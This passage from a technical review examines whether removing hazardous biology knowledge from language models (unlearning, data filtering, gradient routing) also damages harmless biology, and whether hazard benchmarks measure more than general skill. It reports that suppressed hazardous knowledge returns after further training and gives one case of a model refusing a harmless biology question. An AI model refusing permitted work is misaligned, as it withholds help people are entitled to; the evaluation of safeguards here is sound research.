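The two measures also differ in material. TRIAGE uses long research papers, while the behavioural test uses short exam questions. After RMU, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on the harmless biology papers was about 1,200 times its original value, although the model still answered most biology questions as before. Its perplexity on Wikitext did not change. So the large internal shift on adjacent text had a visible effect that the exam could not detect. A scientist who pasted in a harmless paper and asked for a summary might well notice it.

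The disagreement is widest on Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four models tested. Ten of its 12 altered versions scored slightly higher on WMDP than the original, so the usual test showed no loss of hazardous knowledge. TRIAGE nevertheless put six of those ten in the collateral dominant class, with shifts on forget text of up to 10%. After NPO, the model was useless at continuing the hazardous biology papers, with perplexity on them up by a factor of about 10⁴⁰, but it could still answer questions about them, and its WMDP-Bio score rose from 81.5% to 83.0%.

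Ataee and Triantafillou decline to say which measure is right in such cases. The exam may miss damage that a different test would reveal, or Fisher information may reflect changes in the weights that have no practical effect. They conclude only that neither measure can replace the other, and they do not claim that the adjacency gap predicts a loss of harmless knowledge.

Their caution is sensible, and the Qwen results should be repeated before anyone relies on them. All ten versions had the same adjacent scores, 77.5% in biology and 85% in computer security, which is odd for methods as different as RMU and gradient ascent. Qwen3-32B was also the only model they compressed to 4-bit precision for the measurements. In the comparison by Lee, Kim and Jo, this kind of compression disturbed the Fisher-based measure more than it did any of the other 19 measures.

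### Benign scores after further training

Doshi and Stickland and several later groups found that seemingly unlearned knowledge often returned after further training, even on unrelated text. Evaluators now commonly measure the hazard score again after this training. They should measure the benign scores again too, because the second hazard score is as hard to interpret alone as the first.

Ataee and Triantafillou's results for Llama-3.1-8B show why. Each cell gives the percentage score before and after the same amount of further training.

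| | WMDP-Bio | Adjacent biology | Other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9 → 69.4 | 60.0 → 77.5 | 64.7 → 64.6 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9 → 68.7 | 47.5 → 77.5 | 61.4 → 64.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 → 24.7 | 25.0 → 25.0 | 26.8 → 28.7 |

Gradient ascent is the only method whose hazard score stayed low after further training, but the other columns show that it had broken the model and that the training did not repair it. A low hazard score after further training is evidence of lasting removal only if the benign scores are normal then too.

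A recovery in general ability can also be mistaken for the return of hidden knowledge about weapons. When Zephyr-7B was trained further after gradient ascent, its hazard score rose by about 17 points, but its score on the other MMLU subjects also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%. The further training had largely restored the model's general ability, and the hazard score rose with it.

Adaptive RMU's adjacent biology score rose from 19 to 31 correct answers out of 40, returning to the original model's 77.5%. The sample is small, but the rise is too large to plausibly be luck. Much of the collateral loss was therefore suppression, like the loss of hazardous knowledge. Ordinary users still cannot use the suppressed knowledge, because they get the model as released. The recovery is another reason to doubt that a loss of neighbouring knowledge is a sign of deeper removal.

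## Does removing knowledge during training spare neighbouring biology?

Leaving hazardous text out of a model's training data can lower its hazard score with little effect on general tests. The effect on safe virology and other neighbouring subjects is much less clear, because the main experiments did not test the closest of these subjects. The same is true of a related approach, in which developers confine the effect of hazardous text to certain parts of a model and then delete those parts.

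After unlearning, evaluators compare a model's benign control score with its score before unlearning. A model trained on filtered data has no such earlier version, so they compare it with a second model trained on the unfiltered data. The two models can differ by chance because training involves randomness. The developer also has to replace the removed text, usually with more text on other subjects, and this additional training can raise the control score and hide some of the collateral loss.

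### How the filter chose what to remove

In the most detailed public experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens that included many research papers.

The full filter has two steps:

1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms flags any document that contains at least two of them. Another language model extracted the terms from papers in the WMDP forget set.
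2. A classifier estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain hazard-proxy knowledge. The filter removes the document if any part of it scores above about 1%.

In the main training stage, both filters used only the blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million. In the final stage, the "strong" filter again used only the blocklist and removed 9.36% of documents. The "weak" filter added the classifier and removed 4.96%. It replaced these with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science in the training data similar.

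The classifier's training data consisted of about 15,000 hazard-proxy papers and 59,000 harmless ones, rewritten versions of some papers, and a sample of web pages. Most of the harmless papers came from the PubMed collection that Li and colleagues had built as a retain set but could not use with RMU. That problem does not arise here, because the collection trains the filter and not the model. The collection also gives the filter a document-level benign control. The hazard-proxy and harmless papers are research papers from the same database, so the classifier cannot tell them apart just by recognising academic prose.

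The match is poor close to the boundary, however. Li and colleagues had used keywords to exclude papers near the hazardous topics, so the classifier probably saw few examples of safe virology. It may have learned to recognise virology in general. Randomly chosen examples of what the weak filter removed fit this suspicion. They include a study of small RNA molecules in patients with hepatitis B, a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease and an encyclopaedia article on combining antibiotics. (The filter also removed a report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and an article about a cancelled basketball tournament.)

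The blocklist is even cruder. A random sample of its terms includes "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to copy DNA. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to classify about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. By their counts, it found hazard-proxy knowledge in only 11%, although they had instructed it to include borderline cases.

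They also tested the blocklist on 9,782 hazard-proxy documents and 12,884 harmless ones, mostly general biology papers and rewritten versions of them. It caught 98.02% of the hazard-proxy documents, and 58.28% of everything it flagged was hazard-proxy. These figures imply how much harmless material it flagged:

hazard-proxy documents flagged = 0.9802 × 9,782 ≈ 9,588

all documents flagged = 9,588 / 0.5828 ≈ 16,452

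harmless documents flagged = (16,452 − 9,588) / 12,884 ≈ 53%

A filter that removes 8% of the web may therefore remove about half of ordinary biology research. The share of this research removed from the actual training data could be lower, since many papers there may be short abstracts, which have fewer chances to match two terms. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filters' accuracy on that data, but they acknowledge the false-positive rates are probably high.

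### Scores with and without the filtered text

The table gives scores in per cent, with chance-corrected retention relative to the unfiltered model in brackets. The second and third rows use the cleaned subsets of WMDP-Bio.

| | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 (58%) | 39.9 (54%) |
| WMDP-Bio, 868 questions without shortcuts | 43.2 | 33.9 (49%) | 34.7 (53%) |
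| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 26.8 (16%) | 24.4 (none) |
| All of MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 (99%) | 43.2 (91%) |

On the ordinary multiple-choice test, the filtered models kept more than half of the unfiltered model's margin above guessing, but they kept almost none of it when they could not compare the options. The filtered models may have learned enough general biology to rule out some wrong options, which would suggest that filtering spared some neighbouring knowledge. They may also have learned multiple-choice shortcuts that require no biology.

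The third row shows the most thorough removal, but it has no matching control. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology only in the ordinary multiple-choice format, so these results cannot show whether the filtered models also lost much of their school biology in the harder format.

The weak filter lowered the hazard score about as much as the strong one and barely changed MMLU, but the table includes only one model for each filter, so the weak filter's apparent advantage is uncertain. The separately trained models also differed on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scoring 47.1% without filtering, 47.3% with the strong filter and 54.1% with the weak one. Better removal of virology is unlikely to explain the seven-point gain. The replacement documents or chance could explain it, and either could also shift a biology score by a few points.

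O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the hazard scores reflect knowledge. A filtered model might do badly because the filter had removed many exam-style questions, leaving it unfamiliar with the format. They therefore trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both models' scores on the 868 questions rose by about two points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

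The researchers also added deliberately false biology texts to the final stage of training, hoping to lower the filtered models' hazard scores further, but on most tests the scores were more likely to rise. They suspect that biological language, even in false statements, helped the models use clues in the questions. If so, part of the original fall in scores after filtering may reflect less familiarity with biological language in general, which would be a form of collateral loss.

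### Two missing subjects

O'Brien and colleagues made two benign controls from MMLU. One contains 53 of the 57 subjects and no biology. The other contains high school and college biology, which they describe as relevant but harmless knowledge that a model should keep. They excluded virology and medical genetics from both because their topics overlap substantially with WMDP-Bio's.

Leaving them out is reasonable because a filter aimed at virology papers will probably lower a virology score, and the score alone cannot show whether the model lost dangerous precursors or facts any nurse should know. Counting the whole fall as collateral damage would penalise a filter for removing knowledge it was meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues also applied the exclusion to every model they compared, so it did not favour filtering over other methods.

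But the exclusion removes the two subjects most likely to show damage. The remaining controls don't show whether a filtered model can still explain how a vaccine works or how a family inherits a disease. Omitting medical genetics seems especially serious, since much of it concerns inherited disorders and cancer, which have little to do with weapons. It would have been better to report both subjects separately and add expert-level questions that specialists had judged safe.

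The total MMLU score includes the missing subjects, but they make up only about 2% of the test, so a loss in them would barely lower the score.

The biology control is less informative than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues show its results only as bars in a chart, without exact scores, and describe the effects on general abilities as minor. The school and college biology tests together have only 454 questions. If two separately trained models differed in correctness on 30% of them, a test of that size could reliably detect only a loss of about seven percentage points or more. For a model that started at 50%, a seven-point loss would be more than a quarter of its margin above guessing.

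School biology is also the part of biology most likely to survive this kind of filter, because its facts appear on many web pages without the blocklisted technical terms. Many of the documents the filter removed were specialist papers in immunology, infectious disease and public health, and the control contains few questions at that level. In a summary of the project, O'Brien and colleagues write that the small effect of removing about 10% of the data led them to see too little filtering as a more common concern than too much. That seems premature, because their benchmarks hardly cover the specialist knowledge in the removed papers.

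The models are public, so anyone could fairly easily score them on virology and medical genetics, or on a better adjacent control. The released set also includes a model whose filter removed documents only when the classifier gave them a probability above 50%. That filter removed just 0.94% of documents in the main stage and 2.02% in the final one. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this model, but testing it could help show how much neighbouring biology a more precise filter would spare.

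### Comparing filtering with unlearning

Most RMU results do not show whether filtering is more selective, because Zephyr-7B started with much higher scores than these models and its controls included virology. The fairest comparison comes from the same experiment, in which O'Brien and colleagues applied the unlearning method Circuit Breakers to their unfiltered model.

Filtering and Circuit Breakers had similarly small effects on the general controls, including school and college biology. Circuit Breakers lowered the multiple-choice hazard score more, while filtering did slightly better when the evaluator scored each answer separately. Judged by these controls, neither approach was clearly more selective.

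Filtering and Circuit Breakers differed in how they affected a model's ability to use technical text. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers in the WMDP forget set. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. Models altered with Circuit Breakers did badly even when the abstract they were given contained the answer.

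A filtered model seems to keep enough vocabulary and general knowledge to follow a specialist paper, which is encouraging for neighbouring biology. A scientist could probably still ask it to summarise one. RMU, by contrast, can make a model fail at simple questions when a few hazardous terms appear beside them. A filtered model's ability to follow specialist text is also a weakness for safety, since it can use hazardous information that someone gives it.

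Filtering is also clearly more durable. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored the hazard score of the model altered with Circuit Breakers but did not raise the scores of the filtered models, as expected if the filtered models had never learned the material. Any neighbouring knowledge they failed to learn is presumably just as hard to restore, whereas some of the neighbouring knowledge lost through unlearning returns with a little training.

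### What developers have reported

Several large developers have said they filter hazardous text from their training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that these companies had not given precise details of what they removed or how they measured the effect.

Anthropic has published some results. It used a classifier to identify potentially harmful information and trained models from scratch on what remained. On a test of harmful capabilities, a medium-sized model scored 30.8% with filtering and 33.7% without, where guessing would give 25%. The filtered model therefore kept about two thirds of the margin above guessing:

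(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 67%

The benign controls were MMLU, computer code and prose, and none showed a significant drop. These controls suit a company that wants to know whether filtering harms its product in general, but they would barely show a loss confined to virology or microbiology. The hazard score also fell only modestly, so a small effect on other abilities is not surprising.

Rathi (2026) used a closer control in an experiment that filtered single tokens as well as whole documents, aiming to remove medical knowledge and keep biology. This is a demanding test because much of medicine depends on biology. Token filtering became more effective as the models grew. It could also suit mixed documents, because a developer could hide one hazardous passage in a paper from the model and keep the rest. Removing medicine while keeping the whole of biology is still a different task from removing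 a narrow, hazardous part of virology.

Developers can also leave out data when they train models on genomes instead of prose. The training data for Evo 2, one such model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. School exams can't serve as a control for this kind of model. A suitable adjacent control would be tasks on the genomes of other viruses, such as those that infect bacteria, and a more distant one would be tasks on the genomes of cells. If the model did badly on both, the exclusion would have weakened more than its knowledge of the excluded viruses.

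### Routing hazardous knowledge to removable parts

Filtering forces a developer to keep or discard each piece of text. *Gradient routing* lets the developer keep doubtful text by controlling which parts of the model learn from it. It blocks some of the gradients during training, so that chosen text changes mainly a chosen region. The developer deletes that region at the end. (The removable-experts method REX applies a similar idea to a model that has already learned the material.)

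In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried removing virology knowledge during training from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine", "gene" and "cell", and confined what the model learned from predicting them to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units damaged the model broadly. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 1.69 on papers from the WMDP forget set and by 1.94 on general educational web pages.

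The researchers then trained the model briefly on web pages to repair it, and on two papers from the forget set to see whether the lost knowledge would return. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on the hazardous papers but only 0.032 above it on web pages, which are perplexity increases of about 20% and 3%. The gap was nearly as large when they ignored the 20 chosen tokens, so the method had affected more than those tokens.

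The only benign control was general web text. Results on it show that the repaired model could still predict ordinary prose, but they don't measure what it knew about safe biology. The model seems likely to have lost some of that knowledge, because the words "gene" and "cell" appear throughout biology. The benign PubMed papers that Li and colleagues had collected would have been a much better control.

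### Removing biology learned from Wikipedia

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed Selective Gradient Masking, a version of gradient routing, and tested its effect on neighbouring subjects. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove everything it had learned from biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology.

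The training procedure depends on the label of each article:

- On biology articles, the whole model makes predictions, but only the reserved parts learn.
- On a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switch the reserved parts off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, the whole model learns in the normal way.

At the end, the reserved parts are set to zero. The third group matters for neighbouring subjects because an article on medicine may contain a good deal of biology, and a filter has to keep or remove the whole article. With masking, the article stays in the training data, and its biology should mostly change the reserved parts, since these are already the most useful for predicting biology.

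An experiment with a smaller model supports this explanation. The researchers trained it on English and Spanish stories, tried to remove the Spanish, and deliberately left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the model learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. But English and Spanish are far easier to separate than medicine and biology, so the leakage on Wikipedia could be much higher.

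For comparison, the researchers trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without the articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment as well (the strict filter). They tested every model on biology, those three neighbouring subjects, and general subjects such as history and culture.

Raw losses are hard to interpret, so they converted each one into a *compute penalty*. They first measured how the loss of ordinary models falls as the amount of computation *C* used in training grows:

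loss = α × C^(−β)

The penalty is the share of the training computation that an ordinary model could do without and still match the altered one:

penalty = 1 − (ordinary loss / altered loss)^(1/β)

A small difference in loss can produce a large penalty. If β were 0.1, for example, a loss 5% above the ordinary model's would mean a penalty of 39%. A negative penalty means the altered model did better than the ordinary one.

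| Test articles | Weak filter | Selective Gradient Masking | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 38% | 67% |
| General subjects | −10% | 5% | −15% |

The weak filter spared neighbouring subjects best. Its 7% penalty shows that a model trained on every available medicine article still learns medicine less well without biology. The true penalty may be slightly higher, because the training time saved on biology went to other articles, including those on medicine. This extra training is also why both filters improved results for general subjects.

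Selective Gradient Masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. The altered model knew as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computation, compared with 5% for the weak filter, a fivefold difference. But the method's penalty on neighbouring subjects was more than five times the weak filter's.

Shilov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method offers a better trade-off than either filter, because masking always removed more biology when models were compared at equal loss on the neighbouring subjects. However, matching the losses meant comparing the finished masked model with a weakly filtered model from earlier in its training. This is a fair way to compare how selective the methods are, but a developer with a fixed budget would still get better medicine and chemistry from the weak filter, while leaving somewhat more biology in the model.

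They ran RMU on the same Wikipedia model, but only to measure how quickly further training would restore the biology knowledge. Restoring it took 50 steps after RMU and 350 after masking. They did not report RMU's effect on medicine or chemistry, so the experiment does not show which method spares neighbouring subjects better.

The experiment also targeted all of biology, so it is a poor model of removing only hazardous virology. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted articles, because models this small cannot give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. A higher loss on medical articles might mean that a model has learned fewer medical facts, or that it is worse at predicting the articles' biological terms.

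Masking is attractive partly because a single training run could produce two models, a complete one for approved researchers and a public one without the reserved parts. The version in the table would serve those researchers badly because it never learned biology well. Its penalty on the subject was 85% even before the deletion. With looser masking and more reserved units, the penalty on biology was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. The complete model's penalty on neighbouring subjects was then only 3%, but the public version retained more biology than models trained with either kind of filtering.

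## Do hazard scores of unaltered models measure more than general biology skill?

Developers also run hazard tests on ordinary models, usually before release. A high score may mean that a model knows something especially dangerous, or only that it is good at biology. If scores on harmless questions predict hazard scores almost perfectly across many models, the hazard test adds little information. Published results come fairly close to this, but they do not show that hazardous knowledge and general biology knowledge are the same.

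### Predicting one score from another

The usual tool is linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the scores:

hazard score = *a* + *b* × benign score + remainder

The share of the variation in hazard scores that the line accounts for is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared remainders) / (sum of squared distances from the average hazard score)

Li and colleagues published scores for four unaltered models, enough for a small example. The best-fitting line is hazard score = 18.4 + 0.667 × college biology score.

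| | College biology | WMDP-Bio | Predicted WMDP-Bio | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 68.1 | 63.7 | 63.8 | −0.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.6 | 74.8 | 73.5 | +1.3 |
| Yi-34B | 88.9 | 75.3 | 77.7 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4 | 93.9 | 82.2 | 81.0 | +1.2 |

The squared remainders add up to 8.8 and the squared distances from the average to 175.7, so R² is 95%. Yi-34B's hazard score is 2.4 points below the prediction, but this remainder could easily be noise. Its college biology score comes from 144 questions and has a standard error of 2.6 points, which alone could move the prediction by 1.7 points.

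Using the MMLU total instead of college biology also gives an R² of 95%. MMLU's virology questions are much closer to WMDP-Bio in subject but give an R² of only 34%, probably because virology is a poor test. More than half of its questions are faulty, and the four models' scores on it differ by only eight points. A weak control leaves much of the variation in WMDP-Bio scores unexplained for reasons unrelated to hazard.

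Four models are far too few for a firm estimate. The R² is 95%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to nearly 100%.

### Correlations across many models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did a similar analysis with 26 chat models to find out which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They first took each model's scores on 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU, mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and found the direction along which the models differed most. A model's position along that direction is its capabilities score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores across the 12 benchmarks.

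The rank correlation between the capabilities score and accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 0.875. (The paper reports it as −87.5% because it counts high accuracy on hazardous questions as less safe.) Squaring the correlation shows that the capabilities score accounts for about 77% of the variation in the models' ranks on WMDP-Bio. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio correlated more strongly with training compute, at 0.911. The capabilities score also correlated with accuracy on WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity questions, at 0.811 and 0.860 respectively.

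For comparison, a typical benchmark among the 12 must have a correlation of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71) with the capabilities score. WMDP-Bio did not contribute to that score but correlates with it about as strongly as the benchmarks that did, so statistically it behaves like another test of general capability.

Ren and colleagues conclude that models become more useful for weapons as they become more capable. That is plausible, but elsewhere in the paper they treat a high correlation with general capability as a sign that a benchmark is just measuring general capability. They do not apply this criticism to WMDP, because a developer could not use it to present a more capable model as safer. That is true, but it leaves open whether WMDP measures anything specific to weapons. This matters in practice because Li and colleagues suggest that models scoring above some threshold on WMDP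 could be flagged for closer evaluation. With correlations this high, such a rule would mostly flag the most capable models.

The size of the correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. The 26 models range from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, and a wide range of ability makes almost any two tests correlate. Suppose that differences in general ability spread hazard scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that differences in specifically hazardous knowledge add an independent 3 points:

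R² = 10² / (10² + 3²) ≈ 92%

Among models of similar ability, where general differences also contribute only 3 points, R² would be 50%, although the test and the spread of hazardous knowledge are the same as in the first case. Even in the first case, where the remainder is only 8% of the variation, a model with an unusual excess of hazardous knowledge could score six points above the prediction. That might matter a great deal to a safety team.

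The 2024 models are old, and the closest newer result uses a different measure. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested 32 models on generating biological sequences and measured how often the results posed a functional risk. This rate had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how often the models produced valid sequences, and controlling for refusal rates did not change the correlation. Part of the correlation is probably built into the measure, since a sequence presumably has to be valid before it can count as a risk. Still, the pattern matches the one for WMDP-Bio. Skill also distorted the apparent effect of refusals. Among the 27 models that refused at most 90% of requests, those that refused more often tended to pose more risk. The paper attributes this to a "capability confound", because the models that refused some requests were also better at producing valid sequences than those that refused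 few.

Some of the data for a direct repetition already exist. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has general capability scores, scores on a broad biology benchmark and WMDP-Bio scores for the same models. But it plots the general and hazard scores separately against safety scores, not against each other.

### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these questions was close to its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, both before and after RMU.

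This supports WMDP-Bio as a proxy. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored about as well on MMLU's college biology questions as on WMDP-Bio. Unlearning lowered its scores on both WMDP-Bio and the withheld questions, but it kept most of its college biology score. If the withheld questions had tested only general biology, the model should have kept most of its score on them too.

The public and withheld questions could have hazard in common, or they could share expert-level virology, most of which is harmless. The check cannot distinguish between these explanations. To do so, Li and colleagues would have needed a third set, made up of safe questions that were equally difficult and also written by virologists. If the score on that set had held steady, expert virology in general could not explain the result. If it had fallen too, the check would have shown only that RMU damages expert-level knowledge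 of virology.

The nearest substitute in the same experiment is MMLU's virology test, on which Zephyr-7B's score also collapsed. By the check's reasoning, introductory virology would also be a proxy for especially sensitive knowledge, as would almost any subject on which RMU sharply lowers a model's score.

A stronger check would use many unaltered models and all three sets. The relevant quantity is the *partial correlation*, which measures how closely the withheld and public scores agree once the benign score has been taken into account:

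partial correlation = (r_WP − r_WB × r_PB) / √[(1 − r_WB²)(1 − r_PB²)]

Suppose scores on the benign set (B) have a correlation of 0.90 with scores on both the withheld (W) and public (P) hazard sets. If the withheld and public scores have a correlation of 0.81, which would look impressive if reported alone, their partial correlation controlling for the benign score is zero, and skill shared with the benign set explains all of their agreement. If their correlation is 0.95, the partial correlation is 0.74, and the two hazard sets share something that the benign set lacks.

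Li and colleagues mention recall of the literature as another ability that both the public and the withheld questions might measure. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may score well because it has memorised more of the literature. This would also raise its scores on harmless specialist questions.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

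WMDP-Bio mostly tests factual knowledge, while the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, describes how it developed the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience, other experts reviewed them without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image.

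The questions are very hard. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, more than any human expert who had taken the test.

The VCT has no benign control. It excludes general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology judged too hazardous to include. It covers only virology with dual-use potential and closely related methods, so a reader cannot split the score into safe and dangerous parts. SecureBio acknowledges that the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se" and that all its techniques are used daily in beneficial research.

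SecureBio has since built two private tests that use the VCT's approach to practical problems. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs, such as putting DNA into bacteria. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Because the tests share an approach, the MBCT is the closest thing to a matched benign control in this area.

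### Can a reader isolate hazard in developers' reports?

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on all these tests for Meta's own coding model and three other models with public weights. The table shows the scores as percentages. The models' VCT scores are for the 101 questions without images.

| | MBCT (general methods) | VCT | HPCT (high-concern pathogens) | WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
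| Human experts | 33.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 | not given |
| Code World Model | 32.7 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 38.5 | 25.7 | 33.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.8 | 27.3 | 39.4 | 86.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.4 | 40.7 | 48.1 | 86.3 |

The best-fit line for predicting HPCT scores from MBCT scores is HPCT = −9.4 + 1.18 × MBCT, with an R² of 91%. Every model's HPCT score is within three points of its prediction, and the published margins of error on those scores are about eight or nine points. Part of that margin comes from the choice of questions, which is the same for every model, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest. The results can be explained without assuming a separate ability to work with dangerous pathogens.

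MBCT scores also predict VCT scores with an R² of 79% and WMDP-Bio scores with an R² of 84%. But the R² between WMDP-Bio and VCT scores is only 40%. If both tests mainly measured a distinct hazardous ability, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a test of routine laboratory methods. Again, four models are too few to rely on, and WMDP-Bio may be too easy to distinguish the two best models. The comparison is still worth repeating with more models.

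A single model's remainder is hard to interpret. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 56.2% on the MBCT, which covers routine methods, and 64.7% on the HPCT, which covers dangerous pathogens, although human experts found the two tests about equally difficult. Based on the scores of Meta's four models, its expected HPCT score is 57.0%, which leaves a remainder of nearly eight points. But GPT-5.5 is well outside the range of those models, and the 95% prediction interval runs from about 35% to 79%. GPT-5.5 may know an unusual amount about these pathogens, or the wrong options in the HPCT may be easier for a language model to reject.

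Some 2026 evaluations include benign items of roughly similar difficulty, but nobody presents them as a control. Meta lists the MBCT among its tests of dual-use capabilities and compares models with one another on each test. This suits Meta's purpose of deciding whether releasing the model would add to the risk from models that are already available. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also rates its model's biological risk relative to comparable open models. If the new model is no better than its rivals, it matters less for such a decision whether a score reflects hazardous knowledge or general skill. A reader who wants to isolate weapons-relevant ability would need results for individual questions to match them for difficulty, but the SecureBio tests are not public.

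Meta's private tests make it even harder to separate hazardous knowledge from general biology skill. For one of them, experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and wrote detailed laboratory protocols for them. This sensibly avoids creating hazardous material. But the test measures hazardous ability only if skill with a harmless organism carries over to a dangerous one, so its design relies on the two abilities being largely the same.

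Refusals also complicate the comparison. According to SecureBio, Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the MBCT and over 90% of the HPCT. It scored high on the questions it answered, but these may be easier or milder than the rest. The selection also differs between the two tests, so subtracting one score from the other would be meaningless.

Tests in which models carry out whole tasks have similar limits. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents, which are models that can use software tools, on both benign and dual-use biology tasks. Programming a laboratory robot and designing DNA fragments, two of these tasks, require different skills, so a gap between a model's scores on them could reflect programming ability as easily as hazardous knowledge.

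The most realistic evidence comes from trials in which people attempt a task with a model's help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 raised scores on a written protocol by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97. The newer Opus 4.6 was judged slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. Hazardous ability may not have risen with general progress, or the result could be due to chance or safety training. A parallel trial with a harmless protocol of equal difficulty would help distinguish these explanations.

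### One ability or several?

On one view, hazardous biology knowledge and general biology skill are the same ability at expert level. A virologist whose cells keep dying needs the same advice whether the virus is a vaccine strain or a dangerous one, and SecureBio says that the help measured by the VCT applies equally well to both. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, writes that progress in other fields seems to correlate with progress in biology. SecureBio's public dashboard combines its tests into a single "Bio Capabilities Index". If this view is right, no control can separate hazardous knowledge from general skill, because any harmless question that is hard enough will draw on the same ability.

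The opposing view is that existing tests are too broad to separate hazardous knowledge from general biology skill. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes the MBCT, the HPCT and a third test as capturing "distinct slices of capability". Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* considers the VCT much more informative about real risk, because it targets practical knowledge relevant to making pathogens, than a benchmark of general biology research or WMDP, which it likens to a textbook. On this view, even narrower questions would reveal models that are good at biology but poor at the dangerous parts, or the reverse.

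Correlations between hazard scores and general biology scores across unaltered models cannot show whether the two measure the same knowledge. Most developers train on much the same public text, so a larger model tends to learn more of everything. Two kinds of knowledge can therefore increase together and still be separable, just as pupils at better schools may do better in both French and chemistry.

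Experiments that change what a model knows are better evidence, and they count against the strongest form of the one-ability view. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous text out of the training data, WMDP-Bio scores fell clearly, while school and college biology scores changed little. The one-ability view has more support when WMDP-Bio is compared with safe questions on neighbouring topics. None of the five unlearning methods that Diamant and colleagues tested clearly separated the two, although this may only mean that the methods are crude.

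The answer probably differs between facts and skills. The filtered models lacked the facts in hazardous papers but could still use them when given the abstracts. Questions about particular facts should therefore be able to show a difference between models, while questions about solving laboratory problems may not.

A direct test would use pairs of questions on the same technique, one about a harmless virus and one about a dangerous virus, written by the same experts. If the accuracy gap between the harmless and dangerous questions varied across models by more than chance, some models would have knowledge specific to the dangerous viruses. With 200 pairs, a quarter of which had one right and one wrong answer, each model's average gap would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the test could detect only fairly large differences between models. The questions about dangerous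 viruses would also have to stay private.

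## How do benign controls work when the safeguard is refusal?

Many developers leave hazardous biology knowledge in their models and rely on refusal. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, or put a separate filter in front of it. The benign control then measures how many harmless requests the safeguard refuses.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a typical wrong refusal. Two researchers asked several models how a soap-like plant compound breaks open human cells, which is useful when looking for microbes in samples from patients. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and all the other models answered.

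Two rates describe such errors, and subtracting one from the other gives a paired score called *Youden's J*:

sensitivity = hazardous requests refused / all hazardous requests

false-refusal rate = benign requests refused / all benign requests

J = sensitivity − false-refusal rate

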